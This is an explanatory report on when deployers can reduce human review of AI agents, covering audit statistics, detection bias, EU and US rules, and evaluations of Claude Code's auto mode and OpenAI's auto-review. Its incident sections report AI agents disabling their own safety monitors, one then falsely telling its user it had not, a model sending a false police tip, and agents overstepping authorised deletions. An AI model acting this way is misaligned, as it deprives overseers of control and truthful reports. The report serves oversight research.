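With an error limit of 0.5%, the shop can automate 80% of decisions, although the assistant would exceed the limit if it decided everything. The average error rate rises slowly at first because easy cases dilute the hard ones. Going from 80% to 90% adds 1,000 decisions with 21 errors, an error rate of 2.1% among the cases that would no longer be reviewed. The shop should look at that figure as well as the average. It should also confirm its cutoff on fresh cases, since it picked the cutoff after seeing the results.

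Escalation helps only if staff catch the errors in the cases they receive. The escalated 20% contain 76 of the 100 errors. If staff miss 30% of these, about 23 get through, almost as many as the 24 in the automated part. The method also works only if the score ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error. An assistant may misread a new returns policy with no drop in its confidence score, and nobody would then review those mistakes.

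### How deployers limit agents in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. In some of the interviewed teams, a language model gave each response a confidence score. Experts received the low-scoring cases, and staff also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones, because only that sample could reveal confident mistakes.

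The study's best-known result is that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. This result comes from only 60 of the 306 responses, because the main analysis covered only the 86 systems in production or pilot use and every question was optional. With 60 answers, sampling error alone is about 12 percentage points either way. Many respondents also came from the researchers' professional networks and events, so the result is a rough description of practice in 2025.

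The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of caution. Pan and colleagues report that teams limited steps partly because agents plan unpredictably, but also because long runs are slow. The number of steps is also a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do in one of them.

Other restrictions described in the interviews limit the damage more directly. One team's agent investigates software incidents and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Other teams test an agent's changes in an isolated copy of the system first, or give the agent only the permissions of the employee using it. Teams often release to their own employees before customers, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are nearby. This is a sensible first stage, but employees' requests don't represent customers' requests well.

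Few teams seem to have had the data for a statistical gate. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Only 31 survey respondents answered a question about evaluation, and 74% of them used human checking. Only 39% compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed, which would rule out a gate based on human performance. Some errors also took a long time to appear. One team, whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, learned of mistakes through financial losses or delays to patients.

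### How much of a record survives a change

Approval at a gate covers one version of a system. If the shop changes the model, its standing instructions or its tools, the measured error rate applies only to the old version. The old requests remain useful, and so do the staff's judgements of what should have happened, provided that the refund policy is the same. Even a small edit can matter, as when Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code lowered one evaluation score by 3%. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes teams whose instructions and tests depended so heavily on one model's behaviour that a newer model could break the agent. One team kept old models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

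The shop can reuse much of its record by running the new version on the same 2,000 labelled requests. If both versions make the same decision in 1,940 of them, staff need to judge only the other 60. Suppose the old version's four errors are all among the 1,940, and the new version gets three of the 60 wrong. The new version then has seven errors, because it repeats the original four, and it fails a gate that the old version passed. This method works best for single decisions. It can't show how customers would respond to different replies, and it provides no evidence about a tool that the old version didn't have. A new version that passes should still go through a short canary release.

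A system's record can also lose its value even if the system hasn't changed. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. If the vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it to be more accurate for elderly patients, the ward alarms may get worse, because their developer tested them with the old scores.

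### Rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, lets makers get some changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final since August 2025, recommends that a maker's plan describe the changes the maker intends to make to an AI-enabled device, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what their effects will be. The agency reviews this plan with the application to sell the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new application.

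Such a plan resembles a gate, because the maker commits to a test before seeing the result. It suits changes the maker can foresee, such as retraining on more patients, but a company that builds a device on somebody else's language model will struggle to describe what next year's version of that model will do.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such devices go on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, which would make the production record much more important, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). It also proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists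 the kinds of clinical evidence under consideration, from tests on past patient data through shadow deployment to randomised trials. The agency is also considering how to monitor the underlying model as well as the device, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Public comments closed on 19 October 2026. The paper is not draft guidance, so the 2025 guidance on change plans still stands.

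### Rules in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep records and monitor performance after release. A refund assistant would not normally count as high-risk. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and support monitoring after release. *Article 19* (Mishcon de Reya) requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. *Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk) requires providers to collect and analyse performance data to check whether the system still complies with the Act. Neither the logging rule nor the monitoring rule sets an error rate or a number of cases at which a provider may reduce human review.

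The logging duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

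The status of the monitoring duty is less clear, because the regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists it as applying to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. But providers are supposed to monitor compliance with requirements that do not apply until later dates. The amended Act also appears to exempt systems on the market before those dates unless their design changes significantly, so the duty may have little practical effect for now.

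Once the rules apply, a substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* excludes changes in systems that keep learning after release if the provider specified and assessed those changes beforehand. As in the United States, a provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning its changes in advance.

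Schnurr notes that existing EU product safety guidance does not require companies to repeat tests of aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. With a language model, it is hard to know which aspects are unaffected. Schnurr wants the Commission's forthcoming guidelines to settle, among other questions, whether a vendor's switch to a newer model counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr also lists changes to human oversight among those that might affect compliance. On that reading, a company that drops human approval after a good production record may have substantially modified the system, even without changing any code, unless its original assessment provided for that step.

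## Errors that production logs leave out

A production log includes an error only if somebody notices it. The logged error rate is therefore the true rate multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose the online shop's assistant makes 40 bad refund decisions in 10,000, and clerks who check every decision catch one in four of the bad ones. The log then contains 10 errors, a rate of 0.1%, when the true rate is 0.4%. If the shop cuts review to a random tenth of decisions and nobody else reports errors, the log will contain about one error. The logged rate falls by about 90% even though the assistant makes as many mistakes as before.

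The usual confidence bound does not correct for this, because it assumes that somebody noticed every error. For one error in 10,000 cases, the 95% upper bound is about 0.047%, less than an eighth of the true rate. The shop can partly correct the estimate by dividing by the 1,000 decisions that clerks reviewed instead of all 10,000, which gives 0.1%. That is still too low by a factor of four, because clerks approved most of the errors they reviewed.

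The shop can estimate the clerks' chance of catching an error by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many they catch. If they catch 10 of 40, the shop should multiply its logged error count by about four. But *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, cites evidence that planted errors can make detection look better than it is.

Some kinds of error are also detected more often than others. If customers report 80% of wrongful refusals and staff notice 5% of wrongful payments, 20 errors of each kind will appear in the log as 16 refusals and one payment. A team that works from this log will spend nearly all its effort on refusals.

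### Selective labels

A similar problem arises in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases that person before trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. Earlier human decisions determine which outcomes are available for evaluating an algorithm, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample.

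In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem in data on small loans. Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applications. An AI system would have approved 650, including 550 that the officers also approved. Of those 550 borrowers, 30 defaulted. The other 100 never got a loan, so the lender has no repayment data for them. The system's default rate could be anywhere from 30 in 650 (4.6%) to 130 in 650 (20%). More data of the same kind would not narrow this range. The lender also can't safely estimate the default rate of those 100 people from similar borrowers, because the officers may have refused them for reasons they didn't write down.

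Differences between human decision-makers can help researchers study outcomes that would otherwise be missing. Lenient judges release more defendants, so researchers know more of the outcomes in their cases and can test which of those defendants an algorithm would have kept in jail. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, instead randomized whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. They found that risk scores did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score or with a large language model made the decisions worse. D'Amour explains that such a trial can measure the difference between judges with and without AI help exactly, apart from sampling error, but can only put limits on how an AI system would do alone, which a deployer needs to know if it wants to withdraw human review.

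When a company stops reviewing an assistant's decisions, it also stops collecting labels for them. Suppose a shop's clerks check every refund for six months, find that the assistant almost never errs on broken goods, and stop checking those. If fraudsters start sending in photographs of the same cracked kettle two months later, the log won't show the new errors. The shop stopped checking because the error rate was low, and without new labels it can't see that the rate has risen. Labels from escalated cases can't replace the missing ones, because the assistant escalates the cases it rates as doubtful, and the error rate among those is probably higher than in the rest of the traffic.

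### Random audits and weighting

The shop can remedy this by continuing random audits. If staff audit 500 of 10,000 decisions and find 3 errors, each audited decision represents 20, so they estimate 60 errors in all. With so few errors the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to about 175. But the shop knows roughly how far off the estimate may be, which it can't know for a count based on complaints.

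The shop may want to audit large refunds more often than small ones, but then it has to weight the results. Suppose staff audit half of the 1,000 largest refunds and find 10 errors, and audit one in 20 of the other 9,000 and find 3. Each error among the large refunds counts as 2 and each of the others as 20, so the estimate is 10 × 2 + 3 × 20 = 80 errors. Without weights, 13 errors in 950 audits would suggest about 137 errors in all 10,000 refunds.

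This calculation requires the probability that each case would be selected for audit, which a team can't reliably reconstruct afterwards. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) therefore advises managers to store that probability with each case. It also recommends a minimum audit rate in every segment, such as each language or type of customer. If staff never audit refund requests in Spanish, weighting can't correct for the missing cases, even if the overall audit rate is high.

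Missed errors are hard to find because they are scattered among many acceptable cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines job postings that a language model had labelled for a particular feature. About 13% of the postings had the feature, and the model missed 55% of those, so a random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses. In the shop's case, with 40 errors in 10,000, a sample of the same size would contain about one. The paper recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases, and reading more of the unflagged ones where misses are likely.

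An automated grader can make the estimate more precise if the team uses the audit to correct the grader's count. Suppose the grader flags 50 of the 10,000 decisions as errors. Among the 500 decisions audited at random, it flagged 2 errors and staff found 3. The grader's count was one too low in a twentieth of the decisions, so the corrected estimate is 50 + 20 × (3 − 2) = 70. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that this kind of correction is right on average even when the grader's predictions are poor, as long as the team fixes the audit probabilities in advance and draws the cases independently. The paper recommends random human audits as the default for teams that can pay for them, because the audits' validity depends on a procedure that the team controls.

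Such a correction can be large. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used AI to label 19,405 research papers by whether they relied on legally regulated kinds of data. A human reviewer checked 1,000 of them without seeing the AI's labels. After this check, the study multiplied one of its main counts by 0.415, cutting it by more than half.

### Agreement with a reviewer

Random selection doesn't help if the reviewer simply accepts what the assistant proposed. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people show this bias when they use AI for medical diagnosis and other decisions, and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable they are.

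The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate at rating mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the results don't show how often a real product would mislead a radiologist.

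Another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level reached without advice. It also says that people defer more to AI when an answer is harder to check. If so, human review is weakest on difficult cases, where a deployer most needs it.

Some people instead reject AI advice that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups more often rejected correct advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlooked problems that the AI had failed to mention.

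Reviewers distort a log when they accept wrong proposals and when they reject right ones. Suppose the assistant gets 20 of 1,000 refunds wrong, and clerks accept 80% of its wrong proposals and reject 1% of its right ones. They overturn 4 bad decisions and about 10 good ones. The log shows 98.6% agreement, which suggests an error rate of 1.4%, close to the true 2%. But about 10 of the roughly 14 recorded errors were correct decisions, and 16 real errors were recorded as successes. Retraining the assistant on these labels would teach it to repeat the clerks' mistakes.

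A good record may also make reviewers less careful. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, language models reviewed another model's drafts, 30% of which were faulty. When the prompt gave the share as 3%, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When the prompt gave the true share, they always looked something up, and no wrong figure got through. If clerks react the same way, a low logged error rate leads to less checking, which lowers the logged rate further.

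The shop can avoid much of this by auditing blind, as the reviewer in *Governance by Evidence* did. An auditor reads the customer's messages and the policy, decides what should have happened, and only then sees what the assistant did. This takes longer than approving a proposal, so it suits a sample of cases better than all of them.

### Rare, expensive cases and watched systems

Most logged cases are ordinary, and success on them is weak evidence about rare, expensive ones. Suppose the shop gets 4,000 refund requests a day, but only one every five days is for a business order worth more than $10,000. In six months it logs about 720,000 requests, of which only about 36 are for these large orders. Even if auditors find no errors in the 36, the upper bound on the error rate for large orders is about 8%. One bad decision on an order that size costs more than 300 wrong refunds of $30 each.

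*Counting the Bandages* recommends applying the rule of three separately to each kind of task before people stop reviewing it. With a limit of 0.5%, the shop would need 600 large orders, or about eight years of them. Permanently requiring approval for these orders makes more sense, and it takes a clerk a few minutes a week.

If a system can tell when it is being reviewed, as models can often tell when they are in a safety test, its record under review may also fail to predict what it does without review. The refund assistant could infer that it is being reviewed from a standing instruction that a clerk will approve each payment. Random audits are less exposed to this problem because staff can pick the cases after the assistant has acted, so it can't know in advance which decisions will be audited, even if it knows that audits happen.

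### Silent failures in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of errors missing from a system's own records. Wu runs a personal assistant built on language models, which carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to a chat app. By June 2026, it had 4,286 automated tests of its code and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while these tests and checks showed no problem.

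The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of them, often because a message looked thin or hadn't arrived. Automated tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught at once would not have counted as silent.

In one incident, a malformed character made a request fail, and a logging mistake saved the error message where the system kept material for a daily digest. The language model that wrote the digest turned the error text into an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its material mentioned no such crisis, but the system delivered the analysis as a routine report. Each program had completed its task, so there was no failed step to log.

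The 60-day failure was in backups to an external drive. The computer's operating system was blocking both the backups and the tools Wu used to investigate them. Those tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. In another case, 67 of the checks had passed every time for months without running any code. Wu found this only after breaking something on purpose to see whether a new check would fail. Deployers should test their monitors this way before they take a lack of alerts as evidence that the system is working.

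Wu also asked whether the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have prevented it. None could have fully prevented an incident, though two could have given a partial warning. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought to check the aspect that failed. In 13 cases, the checks added afterwards would block at least half of the failures of the same kind. This is a good result for preventing repeats, but it gives little reason to expect the checks to catch new kinds of failure.

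These figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, and an AI collaborator helped write the incident reports and the paper. Wu says the figures aren't an estimate of how common such failures are elsewhere. They also exclude failures that were still silent when the study ended, so the longest silent failures may have lasted well beyond 60 days.

Collections of public incidents also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 53% of 36 verifiable incidents as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or manual review. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) avoids this problem by examining a fixed set of 1,030 agent runs, and it confirmed silent failures in 170 of them, or about 17%. But those runs came from security test sets, so the figure is weak evidence of the rate on live traffic.

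### Clues in users' reactions

Reading every conversation, as Wu did, is impossible for a service with millions of users. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI decides where to look. Language models search stored ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, quote the evidence, and rate the problem's severity from 0 to 7. The models then group the problems by theme. The search covers only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

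Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel program to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether to remove some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT didn't ask, and wrote code that deleted whole rows without making a backup. The fault became apparent only when the user ran the code, lost the data and complained. In other conversations, the models identified problems that the user didn't seem to have noticed.

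The method can find new kinds of failure but can't measure how common they are. If users' moods worsen in 5% of conversations, and those conversations are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would make up only about 10% of all conversations with violations. The other 90% would involve users whose mood stayed the same or improved, such as a customer who has just received a refund that the policy forbids.

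The quality of the search depends on the model that does it. On a set of conversations that human experts had labelled, GPT-5 found more of the real problems and judged their severity better than OpenAI's older reasoning models, o3 and o1. A deployer that upgrades its grader may therefore see more logged errors even if its product hasn't changed. To compare errors before and after the upgrade, it would have to run the new grader on the old conversations.

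### Two incidents reported in October 2026

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about the case, it filled in a form saying that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named there. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit sending forms.

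The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. The tip had gone to the website's spam folder and never reached investigators, which limited the harm but also meant that no detective was likely to notice it and complain. Anthropic had a transcript of what the model did, so the delay came from how long it took someone to recognise the action as an error.

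Searches of stored transcripts can also miss incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic's first scan for unauthorised access during security tests covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but left out a batch containing a fourth, from January 2026. After finding the police tip and similar cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

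In the other incident, the agents interfered with the monitoring itself. On 3 October, an OpenAI agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched Slack, a workplace chat app, and it treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. On 6 October, by OpenAI's dating, a GPT-6 Astra agent was moving a program and removed its safety monitor to match the code it was copying. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agent then told the user it had not removed the monitor.

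OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the company did not rate the incidents among its most severe and had no satisfying explanation for them. It is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Outside evaluators have also found gaps in how AI companies monitor their own agents.

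The formula at the start of this section assumes that the deployer sets the chance of detection. An agent that can edit its own monitoring can lower that chance, so its misbehavior can make the log show fewer errors. A deployer can make this harder by keeping the monitor and the log where the agent has no permission to change them. The deployer also needs an alarm that goes off when records stop arriving, sent through a channel the agent can't switch off. Wu adopted a similar rule after a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed to reach anyone.

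## How production data were used to drop approval prompts for coding agents

Until 2026, Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve every file the agent wrote and every command it ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A developer who wanted a bug fixed might have to approve an edit, a test run, the installation of a missing program and a second test run within a few minutes.

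Between March and October 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with an automated check called auto mode. It released the check on 24 March as a research preview for Team plan customers and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most other Claude apps on those plans. The company published data from real use to support the change, and outside researchers also tested the check.

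Developers can still review the finished code without the prompts, but some of an agent's actions leave no trace in it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data and that reading a file can expose passwords. For actions like these, the prompt may be a person's only chance to step in.

### The check in outline

In auto mode, a second language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user authorised, and the agent then looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to prompt the user. Some actions that Anthropic considers low-risk skip the check.

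Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company tuned the check mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but takes a step its user would not have allowed. In incidents from Anthropic's internal log, agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

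Users who disliked the prompts could already switch off permission checks or run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. But a sandbox takes work to set up and maintain. Anthropic presented auto mode as a compromise between having users approve everything and running without permission checks.

### How users supervised the agent before auto mode

A month before the release, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how much freedom people were already giving its agents. The study used millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of those sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

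Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping. Anthropic concluded that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

This is plausible, but the comparison is partly between different kinds of people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged at least about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

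A rise in interruptions does not show that users catch dangerous actions. In Anthropic's classification, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 actions taken through its API and estimated that only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and each user message leads to around ten actions. If each of those 40 actions had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about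 27% of sessions (1 − 0.992⁴⁰) would include at least one. The real share is probably lower because irreversible actions tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, and API traffic also differs from Claude Code traffic.

In the same study, 73% of API actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. Anthropic also could not see what happened to an agent's work afterwards, and could not always tell real use from a test.

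### The deployment overhang argument

Anthropic concluded from the February study that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, which it called a "deployment overhang". If so, approval prompts were limiting agents that could do more on their own. Anthropic gave three main pieces of evidence.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked without stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic inferred that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could already have done more.

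Run length does not measure errors, however. A 45-minute turn may end in a working program or a deleted database, and both would count equally. A turn can also last longer because the task is harder or the model is slower. The figure describes one turn in a thousand, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Even if users' growing trust caused the rise, the study would still need evidence that the agent was reliable enough to justify that trust.

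Anthropic also compared Claude Code's longest turns with results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR measured how long a human would need, while Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. METR's tests also had no real-world consequences. Even if the figures were comparable, a 50% success rate would be a weak reason to stop checking an agent's work.

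The third piece of evidence does include outcomes. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that results could improve while people intervened less. But Claude rated the difficulty and success of each task, and these users were unusually expert. The models also improved over those months, so the fall in interventions may not have caused any of the gain.

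Anthropic's June follow-up measured success more carefully, in about 400,000 sessions. A model read each transcript, and the strictest measure also required evidence of success, such as passing tests or saved code. Sessions met this measure 28% to 33% of the time when the user seemed to have at least intermediate expertise, and 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice. The rates of at least partial success were 91% to 92% for the more expert users and 77% for novices. Anthropic says it does not observe what happened in the real world after a session. A session can also count as successful even if the agent damaged something else while finishing its task.

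A direct test of the overhang would compare how often agents cause harm on similar tasks when people give them more or less freedom. The February study did not make this comparison, but it still recommended against rules that require a human to approve every action, on the grounds that they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Whether that is right depends on how many dangerous actions people stop and how many an automated check would stop instead.

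### The first evaluation

In March, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode. To measure false positives, it ran the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' Claude Code sessions. The check wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. To measure false negatives, Anthropic used 52 real overeager actions, and the check let through 17%, or about nine.

The second result is much less certain because the sample is so small. For a share p̂ observed in n cases, a standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) is

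[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With nine misses in 52 cases, this gives 19.6% plus or minus about 10.2 percentage points, or roughly 9% to 30%. The check might therefore miss one overeager action in 11 or nearly one in three. To get within three points either way, Anthropic would need about 600 cases.

Real cases are scarce because one enters the test set only if the agent attempts something dangerous during real work, somebody notices, and the company records and labels it. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, collecting 600 cases would require reviewing about 6 million actions and recognising every dangerous one.

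The 52 cases are also not a random sample, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it later. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody recognised, and the check may be more likely to miss those too. Anthropic also used the set to tune the check and compare alternative designs, so the check may score better on these cases than it would on new ones. The confidence interval does not account for this.

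Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of real actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first flags, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but incorrectly inferred that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

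Error rates alone are not enough to estimate how much harm to expect. If the check misses 17% of dangerous actions, about 1.7 dangerous actions get through in every 10,000 actions when one in 1,000 is dangerous, but only about 0.017 when one in 100,000 is. Anthropic did not report how often its agents attempt dangerous actions.

OpenAI also had too few real dangerous actions to measure misses when it built a similar feature for Codex, so its researchers used invented cases. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewing model caught 90.3% of the overeager actions in those cases and approved 99.1% of the requests it received from OpenAI's internal traffic. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval under the old settings, but only three stopped for a person with the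 new reviewer.

OpenAI's staff adopted the feature quickly, and Trębacz and colleagues say its growing share of internal use made them more confident about releasing it widely. Growing use shows that people find the feature convenient, but it is much weaker evidence of safety, because staff would also like a reviewer that approved too much, at least until something went wrong. The researchers warn that the feature offers no guarantees and that people misled it in tests.

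### An independent stress test

In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), working outside Anthropic, reported a much worse result for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request authorised some targets but not others with similar names. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel the stale job for one ticket when the same list included jobs for other tickets or other people. The researchers varied how explicit the request was, how many targets it covered and how much damage a mistake would do.

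The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, a false negative rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions (about 20%). Auto mode did not review some actions, but even among those it did review, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones.

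The difference between 81% and 17% is far too large to be due to chance, but Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests used different kinds of cases. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which an agent had happened to go too far. The stress test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the check had to work out which ones the user meant. A check can do well on the first kind of case and badly on the second, so its overall miss rate depends on how often each occurs.

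Vague wording does not seem to have made the tasks hard, though that explanation is reasonable. The miss rate was 81% for the most explicit requests and 88% for the vaguest, with no steady rise in between. The kind of task mattered more, with the removal of stored files accounting for 78 of the 115 misses. Without those tasks, the miss rate would have been 64% (37 of 58).

The stress test used only Claude Sonnet 4.6, in an artificial computing environment, and ran each request once. Another language model decided which actions were unauthorised, although a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. Anthropic has changed the check since April, so the 81% figure may no longer apply. The researchers also ran the same requests with all permission checks switched off. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely this way and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of about four tasks.

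A small change in a test's wording can greatly change this kind of result. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstepped on harmless tasks such as tidying a folder. Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what the user had authorised, but it did so in 17.1% of cases when that statement was deleted and everything else stayed the same. This is the agent's own rate of overstepping with no check in place, and its closeness to the 17% that auto mode missed is a coincidence. Real users seldom list everything an agent may not do, so a test that spells out the limits will make the agent look safer than it is.

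Qu and colleagues also found large differences between products that used the same model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, and in up to 27.7% in a more permissive product. Stopping to ask may prevent harm even when the person answering is inattentive, because the agent does less before it stops. A model's record in a product that asks often is a poor guide to how it will behave in one that rarely asks.

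### Approval rates and fatigue

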